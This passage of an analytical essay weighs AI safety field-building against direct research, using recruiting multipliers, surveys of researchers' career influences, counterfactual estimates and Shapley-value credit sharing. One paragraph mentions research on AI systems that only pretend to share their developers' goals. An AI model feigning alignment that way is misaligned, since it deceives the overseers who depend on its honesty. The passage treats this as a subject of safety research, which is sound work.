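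Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the even split would require far more recruiting. In 2014, GiveWell's recommendations had directed about $40 million, while meta work of any kind received only a couple of million, less than 5% of the total. Reaching 50% would therefore take a roughly tenfold increase. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%, so although he was defending recruiting, he favored a smaller share for it than Wildeford, its critic, had proposed. Wildeford called Todd's point a fair criticism, but said he was advising readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who liked meta work more than the movement as a whole did. Todd thought forum readers gave a misleading impression anyway, because the people keenest on recruiting run the events and talk to everybody else.

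Shah also wanted recruiting organisations to have more money, and thought most of them were doing great work. But he worried that donors impressed by large multipliers would overfund them in the future.

Schubert argued that people are biased against indirect work because they can see the effects of direct work. He said that most people before the Scientific Revolution had jobs like producing food, and that progress came as more of them worked on better ways to produce it. Wildeford agreed about people in general but thought that effective altruists had the opposite bias. The history also supports Schubert less than it seems to, because a better plough helps with farming directly, while a recruiter's contribution depends on what somebody else decides to do.

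Field-builders in AI safety describe something like Schubert's bias. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, training programmes arrived later than the field needed them and still have lower status than the research organisations they helped build. 80,000 Hours finds that most people with the right skills for field-building are drawn to more direct roles. Both sources have a stake in field-building, but their complaint is at least about people's preferences rather than how much money recruiting gets.

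Wildeford offered two warning signs in how money is spent: the ratio of meta funding to direct funding, and the average number of levels between funded projects and direct work, weighted by how much money each project receives. The ratio can be estimated roughly for AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that the capacity-building team granted over $150 million in 2025, which is nearly 40% of Coefficient Giving's total AI safety funding that year as given in the funder digest. That share is about twice the top of Todd's range.

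The true share is probably lower. The team also covers other catastrophic risks, and part of the fellowship money pays for the fellows' research. The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. Even so, Todd's defence that recruiting gets only a small share of the budget no longer applies to the largest funder.

### What the next dollar buys

A high average return does not show that a programme should grow. Shah compares recruiting organisations with the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets. The foundation's next dollar buys nearly the same thing as its last, although the nets may go to a place with somewhat less malaria. A recruiting organisation does many different things and, if well run, funds the best ones first. An extra dollar then goes to its weakest activity, which may return far less than the average.

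At the time, Giving What We Can advertised that it raised $104 for effective charities for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah considered those assumptions very pessimistic too, but said he would not be surprised if, under them, the next dollar brought in less than one dollar. He noted that a new activity can use the website and office the organisation already pays for, which would raise the return on the next dollar, but he guessed that this effect mattered much less.

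Giving What We Can has since published lower averages. Its multiplier fell from 30 for 2020–2022 to 6 for 2023–2024, while its yearly costs rose about 2.5-fold. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it achieved about half as much each year. The organisation blames slower growth in effective altruism, one-off costs from becoming independent, and diminishing returns on spending meant to help it grow. It also changed how it values a pledge. The drop is therefore a poor measure of what an extra dollar did, but it does show how badly a past average can predict the next few years.

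A falling average can also be a sign of good management. An organisation that wants to do as much good as possible should keep expanding while an extra dollar still brings in more than a dollar, even if that lowers its average. Giving What We Can says it aims to increase its total impact, and that a high multiplier on a small budget would not achieve this. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* gives a multiplier of 7 and warns that this is also an average of past results.

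The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), an outside research group, tried to estimate the marginal return in *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*. It estimated that an extra dollar spent on promoting pledges in 2025 raises about $13, with a range from $0 to $100. To allow for diminishing returns, CEARCH assumed that the first tenth of the budget buys 10 units of impact, the next tenth 9, and so on down to 1. The last 30% then buys 6 of the 55 units, or 11%, so a dollar there has a little over a third of the impact of the average dollar.

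CEARCH's figure for a marginal dollar is higher than Giving What We Can's own figure for an average one, so the two organisations must disagree about more than diminishing returns. Applying CEARCH's ratio of marginal to average returns to Giving What We Can's more cautious average of $7 gives about $2.50 for the next dollar. That is well above the one dollar that Shah doubted, but it depends on a curve that CEARCH chose because it was smooth, and CEARCH itself called the uncertainty "radical".

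Shah also said that several organisations may each claim credit for the same person, and that nobody knows how fast the movement would have grown without those organisations. Both points affect how many recruits a programme can claim as its own.

A commenter named Howie then suggested two more traps. A community may learn more by doing direct work, because it gets better feedback and understands particular problems in more depth. The most valuable skills and contacts may also be specific to one cause, and people often have to work on that cause to acquire them. He asked whether, in ten years, the community would rather have people with a decade of recruiting experience or a biologist, a computer scientist and a lawyer. Howie left open whether a community learns faster by teaching its members or by recruiting people who already know the subject. If recruiting is faster, his example could favour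 it, as long as it brings in subject experts rather than more recruiters.

### Which traps apply to AI safety training

Wildeford was mostly concerned with people who promote effective altruism in general and hope that good projects will follow. A programme that trains AI safety researchers has already chosen a cause and teaches the skills that cause needs, and its participants often do research before they finish. The experiment on owls and number sequences described earlier came out of a training fellowship, so that programme would have produced something useful even if every fellow had then left the field.

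The chain for a fellowship like MATS is therefore short: the programme selects someone, he does research with a mentor, and he may get a job and do more. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a rough idea of how often fellows stay in the field. It covers more than 600 alumni of nine late-stage fellowships and reports, as a preliminary result, that around 80% still work in AI safety. This looks much better than the 30% of pledgers still recording donations after five years, although the two figures measure different things over different periods. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also reports that 11% of the fellows did another fellowship, which is a mild version of Club Club if the second one taught them little.

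University groups have a longer chain. A funder pays Kairos, Kairos supports organisers, and their groups bring in students. Some of those students win fellowships, and some of the fellows become researchers. This is almost exactly the plan Wildeford described, except that it ends in research instead of donations, and it deserves the extra scrutiny he recommended. Adam, the Harvard student who ended up at Redwood, is evidence that the whole chain can work, but his case doesn't show what share of students it works for.

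The problem with averages applies to both fellowships and university groups. A count of alumni in AI safety jobs is closer to the goal than a count of graduates, but it gives no information about the next person a programme would admit if it expanded, or about how good anyone's research is.

People who have already chosen AI safety are less troubled by uncertainty about which cause matters most, but they disagree about which research is useful. Field-builders can avoid that question by letting mentors choose the projects. *now what why field builders need more skin in the game* criticises this habit. Its author, who has done both field-building and research, worries that mentors at AI companies may have odd incentives about what to study, and that a programme full of them makes everyone's research more alike. The essay also restates Wildeford's main fear for AI safety, that although getting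 two more people into the field is great, nobody would be left to do the research if everyone did only that.

The author's evidence is about people who get stuck between introductory courses and research. Some students who had taken BlueDot's course about three years earlier thought that a few courses in a row would make them AI safety researchers. They then found it very hard to get into MATS or similar programmes, and a couple lost interest in the field. The author has talked to people who took introductory programmes more recently and thinks the problem remains. This evidence comes from a few conversations rather than a survey, but it illustrates how recruiting can fail even as the number of course graduates grows.

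Howie's point about skills matters more for the staff than for the trainees. The trainees learn to do research, while the people who train them may spend years without practising it. The essay's author recommends that field-builders first spend about six months trying to do research themselves, so that they understand the work they are recruiting people for. Someone with five years would still have four and a half for recruiting. Even if her own research were worthless, she would accomplish more overall if the experience made her more than 11% better at recruiting.

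## The view that excellent research recruits best

Good research attracts people, who read the results, take up the open questions and ask to work with the researcher. The multiplier formula leaves this out, so it understates what a good researcher loses by spending a year recruiting instead. In the earlier example, the recruiter caused 3.15 years of research by giving up one of her own. If her research would also have drawn in newcomers who went on to do another year's worth, she gave up two years, and the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

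In the last of his five traps, Wildeford argued that good direct work is sometimes the best way to grow a movement. His example was GiveWell, which spent little on marketing and concentrated on its research into charities, yet attracted many donors, including a large foundation. Wildeford quotes GiveWell as saying that much of its most valuable publicity came from enthusiasts who had sought it out. GiveWell thought the quality of its research, and how well its audience understood it, had mattered most for its growth.

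This is GiveWell's own account, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown with more advertising. The research was also what its donors wanted. Someone with $1,000 to give can act on a recommendation the same day, while a student who admires a paper about neural networks may need years of training before she can add to it. GiveWell is also a "meta" organisation, as Wildeford says, because it directs other people's money, so its history supports doing meta work well more than it supports choosing direct work instead.

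Research could bring people into AI safety by proving that a problem can be worked on, by giving newcomers tools and open questions, by producing mentors, or by making the subject respectable to established scientists. One branch of the field has grown enough since 2020 to provide a test of all four.

### The case of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. Its practitioners compare it to turning a compiled program back into code that a programmer can read. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in March 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers studying image-recognition networks. Researchers from that project later moved to Anthropic, where the work turned to language models in 2021.

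A 2022 finding illustrates the appeal of this research. A language model that reads "ABABA" will predict that "B" comes next. The Anthropic team traced this to components that work together, some of which detect an earlier "A" while others identify what followed it. The finding explains only a tiny part of what a language model does, but other people can check the explanation, and it made the larger problem of understanding these models look less hopeless.

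But specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been doing similar work for years. They were publishing analyses of the insides of language models by 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular in the discipline. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community often reinvented the older one's methods and rediscovered its findings. Both have worked in the older tradition, so they may be quick to notice the similarities, but they cite many precedents.

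NLP researchers had shown that the problem could be worked on, but this wasn't enough to recruit people worried about AI risk, who formed a separate community. Many came from outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. The Anthropic papers reached them on forums they already read and gave them a reason to care. The results probably helped, but the argument about risk better explains why these particular people came.

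Tools had a quicker and more visible effect. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it represents. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which try to separate this mixed activity into features with one meaning each. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. But the Anthropic team produced at least one of these, and other established interpretability researchers contributed too. A new tool can move researchers between topics without adding anyone to the field, and a list of papers doesn't show how many of the authors were new.

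Researchers have also written down what remains to be done. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from several universities and companies, including MIT, Tel Aviv University and the start-up Goodfire. A list like this is both research and field-building, since only people who know the subject can write it, and a student can pick a project from it without knowing any of those people.

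Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and a leading figure in the subject, is a good example of what a mentor can do. He told his story for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. At 14, he found the effective altruism community through Harry Potter fan fiction. He made friends in the community through a summer programme and the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was sure of it, and he spent a year on internships at three research groups. Then he took a job at Anthropic, where Olah was his mentor, and found that interpretability suited him. After that, he says, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety.

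Olah's mentoring seems to have settled what Nanda worked on and made him much more likely to stay. But fiction, a summer programme, a student group and a careers adviser had all influenced him before he met Olah at work. Nanda later wrote a popular guide to the subject, so Olah's mentoring also helped produce someone who teaches others.

Research on other sciences supports the idea that leading scientists make the people around them more productive. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his co-authors studied eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly, and found that their collaborators published less afterwards. In later work, they found that outsiders who had not collaborated with these scientists contributed more to the field after the deaths. A leading scientist may therefore help collaborators while discouraging outsiders from entering the field. These fields were established and had entrenched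 leaders, so this deterrent may be weaker in a subject as young as AI safety.

Mechanistic interpretability was slow to gain academic recognition. Until mid-2023, its researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some people in AI safety argued against publishing because it might help make AI more powerful. The first academic workshop on the subject was held in 2024 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced the workshop, called it a "lagging indicator" of the subject's growing legitimacy. If that is right, academic recognition followed the early growth and cannot have caused it.

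Recognition may have helped the field grow. The second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many NLP researchers had begun to call their work "mechanistic", which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to money and students. Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for the subject, and student societies discussed it over free pizza. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academia had not broadly adopted the term, while *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes previously scattered communities as increasingly converging on it.

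### Papers or training programmes?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, a 5.6-fold rise. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) warns that AI tools probably account for part of this, because they make it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% to 24%, and these papers contained more AI-generated text than average. Excluding single-author papers, submissions still rose from about 130 to about 600. Some of those are AI-written too, and many authors submit more than once, so the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than the number of papers.

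In another count, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds 100 papers on the subject at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. It attributes the growth to the spread of large language models, which people want to understand because they now use them in medicine, law and national security. If this is right, many newcomers would have arrived even without brilliant founding papers or any training programmes.

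Training programmes did bring some people into interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a "key point of entry" for those who come from outside machine learning. MATS started in 2021, the same year that Anthropic's researchers began publishing on language models, so we cannot use the dates to separate the programme's effect from that of the papers. In their review of the winter 2023–24 round, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report 63 fellows and 20 mentors. They planned to have fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability, which suggests that the subject had become a larger part of the programme than its organisers wanted.

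Bergal's funder has broader evidence about what brings people into the field. In 2023, her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. No technical paper was among the common answers. Nine people named Redwood Research, which was doing excellent research at the time, but seven of them meant its bootcamps.

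Writing about why AI might be dangerous did much better. Thirty-seven people gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, as an answer, and 12 gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is a work of research as well as persuasion, so the view that research recruits best has more support if research is defined broadly.

The survey has weaknesses. Bergal says that her team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that knowing who was asking may have brought those organisations to mind. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before the interpretability boom. And respondents may remember the friend who invited them to a reading group but forget the paper that convinced them there was something to work on. Even so, 82 people named university groups and only 2 named Redwood for anything other than its bootcamps,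 a gap that is hard to explain by faulty memory. The most plausible reading is that programmes and arguments about risk brought most of these people into the field, while research had more influence on which topic they then chose.

### What another good paper adds

Replying to Wildeford's fifth trap, Schubert said that people prefer work with visible effects, so direct work is useful for recruiting and easy to explain in a short conversation. But he thought that a few good examples would be enough and that more would bring in few extra people.

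His point is convincing about proof that the problem can be worked on. A student who doubts that anyone can understand a neural network needs to see it done once or twice, and further demonstrations will hardly affect her. His point is much less convincing about mentors. In the winter 2023–24 round, MATS mentors averaged about three fellows each, so one more good mentor could train people whom the existing twenty had no time for. New tools fall in between. Sparse autoencoders attracted a burst of work even though the field already had impressive results, because they gave people something new to try. But few papers introduce a method that others want to use.

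Visible success may also attract people to the wrong problems. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of support from MATS or a small grant. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. After enough rounds of this, most of the field is working on whatever is easy, whether or not it matters. Wentworth compares this outcome to a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

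Wentworth's main complaint is that effective altruism student clubs have mostly recruited ordinary science and engineering students, who he thinks cannot make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with about the technical ability of a physics postdoc, and he thinks no training programme can replace their years of study. But his story of Alice and Bob is also a problem for anyone who relies on research to recruit. Bob has results to show newcomers and Alice has none, so the next student is more likely to follow Bob.

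Mechanistic interpretability may be an example. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls it "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field", but compares it to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing basic physics with particle colliders when someone is about to switch the reactor on. If this is fair, the subject's prestige has drawn able people away from more urgent work. Saphra and Wiegreffe are much more enthusiastic, but they also note that people in AI safety question its value. They expect that many researchers would leave if the community turned against it.

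Wentworth says that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, and he does not try to prove that the field has chosen badly. A later reviewer of his post accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and argued that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. That reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the bias in what newcomers see. A training programme can correct for that bias by choosing different mentors, as MATS planned to do with interpretability, but a researcher has little control over who reads her paper and decides to do something similar.

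### MATS and Redwood

Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, has compared MATS and Redwood as two philosophies. If research were clearly the better way to build the field, he would be well placed to notice and would have good reason to say so. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he instead says that MATS has helped to produce "a huge amount of AI safety research that I'm happy exists".

Shlegeris already knew that MATS had succeeded when he said the early case against working on it got "wrecked by posterity". Someone deciding in 2021 had to weigh the chance that it would fail and be forgotten, and Shlegeris does not estimate how often new programmes fail. His verdict is still good evidence that always preferring research would have led to at least one serious mistake.

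The career histories Bergal collected also make the two philosophies look less separate than he describes. Adam, the Harvard student who met Shlegeris at a retreat, came to Redwood as a MATS fellow. Max Nadeau had a place as a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp and three weeks to learn the material. He planned to stay in the area for three days but stayed six weeks, became an intern at Redwood, and now makes grants for technical AI safety research at Coefficient Giving. Redwood used field-building to find its researchers, and MATS needed organisations like Redwood to supply mentors and jobs.

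A training programme can also lead to a new research organisation. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing some AI safety research during his doctorate when he joined MATS in early 2023. There he became convinced that the biggest danger was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for this. He developed a research plan, met the people who would join him, and founded Apollo Research to do that work. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him. Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", though he also credits personal grants and the donors who paid for its first months.

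### When someone has to choose

Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little field-building. He wants researchers to spend more time on it, and he says that field-building and direct research each make the other more valuable. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to take part in field-building and plans to do a good deal of it himself.

A simple model shows why complements call for a mixture. Suppose a researcher spends a share f of her year on field-building, and that a full year of it would bring in k years of research by other people. If her success as a recruiter has nothing to do with her own research, the total is

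(1 − f) + k × f

and she should recruit full time whenever k is greater than 1. Suppose instead that people listen to her only because she is an active researcher, so that her recruiting becomes less effective in proportion to the research time she gives up. The total is then

(1 − f) × (1 + k × f)

which is largest when f = (k − 1) / 2k. If k is 3, she should spend a third of her year on field-building, and the total rises from 1 to 1.33. If k is 10, the best share is 45%, and no value of k takes it above half.

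The model is too strict for most field-building, because a recruiter can rely on somebody else's research. A MATS fellow can benefit from working with Hubinger even if the MATS staff publish no papers. Research and field-building can therefore complement each other across the field while most people specialise in one. Greenblatt's advice applies best to tasks that need an active researcher, such as mentoring, judging applicants' work, or talking to students at a retreat.

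Those tasks can take little of a researcher's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher spends one day a week for 12 weeks mentoring three full-time fellows. She gives up 12 days of research, and the fellows work 180 days in total. If they would otherwise have done no safety research, their work makes up for her lost time when a day of it is worth one-fifteenth of a day of hers, even without counting anything they do later. The programme's own costs raise that threshold, but a few hours of mentoring would still be a good use of time for many researchers who don't want to become field-builders.

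The choice is much harder for someone who could either found a programme or take a job at a large research organisation, because founding a programme leaves little time for research. Bergal is talking about these people when she says that many recent hires would do more good as field-builders. The view that excellent research recruits best gives them only a weak reason to stay in research. Typical new hires will do useful work, but they are unlikely to publish something that draws strangers into the field, and they may not be ready to mentor anyone for a few years. In their case, the multiplier needs only a small correction to account for the people their research would have attracted.

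For someone like Olah, the correction could be large enough to reverse the answer. It is also larger for new lines of research. In 2020, a programme could not have trained people in mechanistic interpretability as Olah understood it, because he and his colleagues were still working out how to do it.

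## How many recruits would have come anyway

Once a subject is well known, people want to work on it without anyone recruiting them, so a training programme will admit some who would have entered the field anyway. The multiplier formula accounts for this with the term c, the share of recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Nobody has measured c well for any AI safety programme.

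### Never, later or less well

Suppose a programme trains a man who then does safety research for thirty years. The programme added all thirty years if he would otherwise have become an actuary, but only two if he would have found the field by himself two years later and retired on the same date. In the second case, counting his whole career would overstate the programme's effect fifteenfold.

A recruit might also have entered the field at the same time but with poorer training, and done work worth 20% less. Over thirty years, that loss equals six years of research. Training a committed person well enough to prevent it therefore does three times as much as bringing him in two years early.

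Recruiting someone two years earlier can add two of their most productive years. Suppose human research matters for only ten more years, and a researcher produces 0.1 units of value in the first year, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1 in the tenth. Someone who starts now produces 5.5 units in total, while someone who starts in two years produces 3.6. The difference of 1.9 units comes from the ninth and tenth years of work, which the later starter never reaches, and is more than a third of the earlier starter's total. When little time is left, it therefore matters less whether a recruit would otherwise have come late or not at all.

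Real recruits describe all of these situations. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but says a career grant and a fellowship made them useful much faster. The notes to 80,000 Hours' 2018 review describe a policy adviser in New Zealand who had already decided to work on threats to humanity's survival when he asked for advice. He then took a highly ranked security studies degree in Washington. He put the chance that he would have taken that path anyway at under 50%, and thought he might have taken a less prestigious degree at home instead.

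A programme's recruits are usually a mixture. For example, a programme might have ten recruits with thirty-year careers. Without it, two would never have entered the field, five would have entered two years later, and three would have entered at the same time but done work worth 10% less. The programme added 60 + 10 + 9 = 79 years of research out of 300, so c is about 0.26. If its staff asked the ten whether they would be in the field today without it, seven might truthfully say no, and the staff could report a figure of 70%. Two of those seven account for about three-quarters of the programme's effect, but they give the same answer as the five who would have entered two years later.

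Recruiting can still be worth the time if it only brings people into the field sooner. In the earlier example, a year of recruiting brought in three people, each half as good as the recruiter, with ten years left in which research matters. If all three would otherwise have come two years later, the multiplier is 3, almost the same as when 30% of them would never have come. The recruiter breaks even when they arrive eight months sooner than they otherwise would. The objection that recruits "would have come anyway" is therefore much weaker if it means they would have come eventually.

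### What people in the field remember

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people what influenced their careers, first in 2020, when it was still Open Philanthropy, and again in 2023. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports the first survey. The funder's advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good for the long-term future, for example in AI safety, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Of the 242 invited, 217 replied. Each could claim $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

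Respondents divided credit for their expected impact unevenly among 34 listed influences. Organisations received 60–70% of the total, books and other writing 20–30%, and local groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. A separate question also covered conversations with particular people, which received about 30%, while organisations received about 40%. University groups received most of the credit given to groups, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received around half. Many of these results give more weight to respondents whose careers the funder's advisers thought more valuable, so they partly reflect the advisers' opinions.

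In the 2023 survey, 329 people named the four main influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. They included employees of AI companies, staff at research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding, and that 12% named the EA Global or EAGx conferences, where people interested in effective altruism meet. One person could give several of these answers, so the percentages cannot be added together to give a share of careers.

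These numbers are large for an open question, which people could also have answered with "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". They make it hard to believe that people barely noticed the programmes and would have done exactly the same things without them. But they do not give a value for c, because people can remember an influence that did not change the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, two universities each have 100 students who worry about AI. One has a weekly reading group, and 20 of its students later enter the field. The other has no group, but 15 enter after reading books and forum posts. All 20 from the first university might call the group a major influence, and they would be right that it shaped how they got there. But if the students are otherwise alike, the group added only five people, so c is 5/20, or 0.25.

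The surveys leave out people who stayed out of the field, like the 85 at the second university and the 80 at the first. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data are "primarily data about success stories" and show little about people who turned away. This omission could hide harm as well as exaggerate benefit. If the reading group had put off two students who would otherwise have entered the field, no survey of the field would include them.

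The funder was also evaluating its own grants, and it chose whom to ask. Rose notes that some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked at organisations on the list. Many respondents probably worked for the funder's grantees, since it pays for so much of the field. This doesn't mean anyone answered dishonestly, but an outside evaluator would have been better placed to ask about programmes that failed.

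The survey data are also old. Rose estimates that people often take two to four years from first encountering the ideas to reaching the point where an adviser would recommend them, and thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018. Only six people in the 2023 survey named MATS, which had started two years earlier. Most respondents to both surveys also found the field before chatbots put AI in the news every day. A student in 2026 will almost certainly hear about AI's risks anyway, so c may well be lower for programmes that introduce people to the subject. It is less likely to have fallen for programmes that offer a mentor, because news coverage doesn't provide mentoring.

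### Looking for a comparison group

To estimate c properly, an evaluator needs to compare recruits with similar people who did not take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published such a comparison. None had followed up rejected applicants, matched participants with similar outsiders or allocated places at random, and every programme that mentioned a counterfactual had asked its participants to estimate it. The audit also criticises the evidence behind Kairos's $50 million, a review of around 80 people that Kairos itself called a "shallow retrospective". It concedes that these programmes are small and busy, and that few of their staff have training in evaluation.

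Oversubscribed programmes could estimate this much better with records they already have. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just either side of it are nearly alike, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the fellowship. If 70% of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety two years later, and 45% of those just below do, the fellowship accounts for 25 of the 70 percentage points, and c is about 0.36.

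This design estimates the effect on the last people admitted, which is what a donor who might pay for more places wants to know. The effect on the best fellows could be quite different. With only 50 people in each group, the difference of 25 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 44 points, so an evaluator would have to combine several rounds. Where mentors pick fellows by judgement, there may be no clear cutoff.

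What applicants do after rejection also affects the comparison. Some get into another fellowship, so for them the study would compare the fellowship with another programme rather than with no programme. Others may take rejection as evidence that they are not good enough, which would make the fellowship look better than it is. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends that every organisation send rejection letters that point people to other ways of learning and contributing. If such letters work, they would increase safety research but reduce the fellowship's measured effect.

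MATS seems well placed to try this. *How many applicants made it to each stage*, part of an analysis of its selection process, gives those counts. But the same analysis has weaker evidence on what happened afterwards. *Where do MATS alumni go* uses a 2025 survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, and warns that successful and engaged alumni are overrepresented. It calls their views on the programme's effect subjective, "not a controlled estimate". *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* invites collaborators to study the counterfactual.

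Evaluators in other fields have done more to measure this. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories* uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships that lead towards government work. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists who were not selected to hold a government job in the following year. They were still more likely to hold one up to eight years after starting, so the fellowships seem to have done more than speed up their entry into government. A 30-point gap would mean that half of the fellows' government jobs were due to the programme if 60% of fellows and 30% of finalists had such jobs, but only a third if the figures were 90% and 60%.

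This is the most encouraging evidence for fellowships, but the rejected finalists may have been less suited to government from the start, since selection committees presumably had some reason to prefer the fellows. The effect could also be larger in AI safety than in government, because rejected applicants have fewer other employers to try, or smaller, because people can start doing research without a job in the field.

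Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work helping animals, ran two randomised trials. One tested a careers call of about an hour, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. The charity registered both designs in advance, but says that methodological problems prevented very conclusive results. The trials show that a small organisation can allocate careers help by lottery, but that getting a clear answer also requires following enough people for long enough.

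Until somebody does this for AI safety, programmes' own estimates are the main alternative. 80,000 Hours developed one of the more careful systems. For each person who changed plans because of its advice, staff judged how likely the change would have been without 80,000 Hours and how much it raised the person's impact. They then gave the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, with negative scores for harm. A change could get 10 points instead of 100 if the evidence that 80,000 Hours had caused it was less convincing. For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person and asked organisations in the relevant field to estimate the person's potential. But the system relies on people knowing what they would have done otherwise, and they might overstate the help they got out of gratitude or understate it out of pride.

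### Several claims on one recruit

Even if each programme's impact were estimated perfectly, adding the estimates together could count the same good several times. In his essay on meta traps, Shah imagines Alice, who hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop on rational thinking, starts a company because of 80,000 Hours, and signs two giving pledges run by different organisations. Each of the five organisations spends $1,000 on her, and she does an extra $2,000 of good. If she would have done none of it without all five, each can correctly claim a return of 2:1, but together they spent $5,000 to achieve $2,000 of good. Shah made up the numbers and expected the real combined return to be better than 1:1, though lower than the organisations' own figures.

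Recruits to AI safety often have a similar history. A student might read 80,000 Hours, join a university group, take BlueDot's course and then do a fellowship. In the 2018 notes, 8 of the 22 people in one group who had substantially changed their plans first heard of 80,000 Hours through the effective altruism community.

In another example from the notes, Sally changes her plans after two groups help her. She would have changed them with either group's help alone, so neither group gets any credit, even though she would not have changed them without at least one of the groups. 80,000 Hours said it knew its system was not ideal but had found no better one.

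In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends a method from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they achieve together. If the parties to a project joined one at a time, each could be credited with the value it added when it joined. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. The values add up to the project's total value, and parties that contribute equally get equal credit.

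In Alice's case, nothing happens until the last organisation joins. Each organisation is last in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a fifth of the $2,000, or $400. That is a return of 0.4:1 on its $1,000, the same as the combined return. Nothing would have happened without Alice either, and if she is also counted as a party, each organisation's share falls to $333.

The shares are unequal when some help is easier to replace. Suppose a student will do six extra years of safety research if she joins her university's group and takes at least one of two similar courses.

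| Order of joining | Who adds the six years |
|---|---|
| Group, course A, course B | Course A |
| Group, course B, course A | Course B |
| Course A, group, course B | Group |
| Course B, group, course A | Group |
| Course A, course B, group | Group |
| Course B, course A, group | Group |

The group adds the six years in four of the six possible orders of the three programmes, so it gets four years of credit, and each course gets one. Counterfactual reasoning about one programme at a time would give all six years to the group and none to the courses.

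Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. In one of his examples, twenty people can each either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them or do a separate project worth 10. Someone who wants to maximise her own counterfactual impact will join the big project, because it fails without her and she therefore counts all 100 units as her impact. If everyone reasons like this, the world gets 100 units instead of the 200 they would have produced separately. Her Shapley value in the big project is only 5, so if she used that instead, she would choose the separate project.

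But a donor could go badly wrong by relying on the shares. If any one of the five organisations in Alice's story had been enough, the first to join would add the whole $2,000. Each would be first in a fifth of the orders, so each would still get $400. Closing one organisation loses everything in Shah's version, but with this change the donor could close four, save $4,000 and lose nothing. Because the Shapley values are the same in both versions, they are a poor guide to the next grant, even though they share past credit fairly.

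A simpler solution for a large funder is to treat its grants as a single decision. Coefficient Giving can estimate how many more people entered the field because of all the programmes it funds, then divide that number by its total spending on them, so that nobody is counted twice. It would still need to know which programmes duplicate each other before choosing what to cut.

### The next applicant

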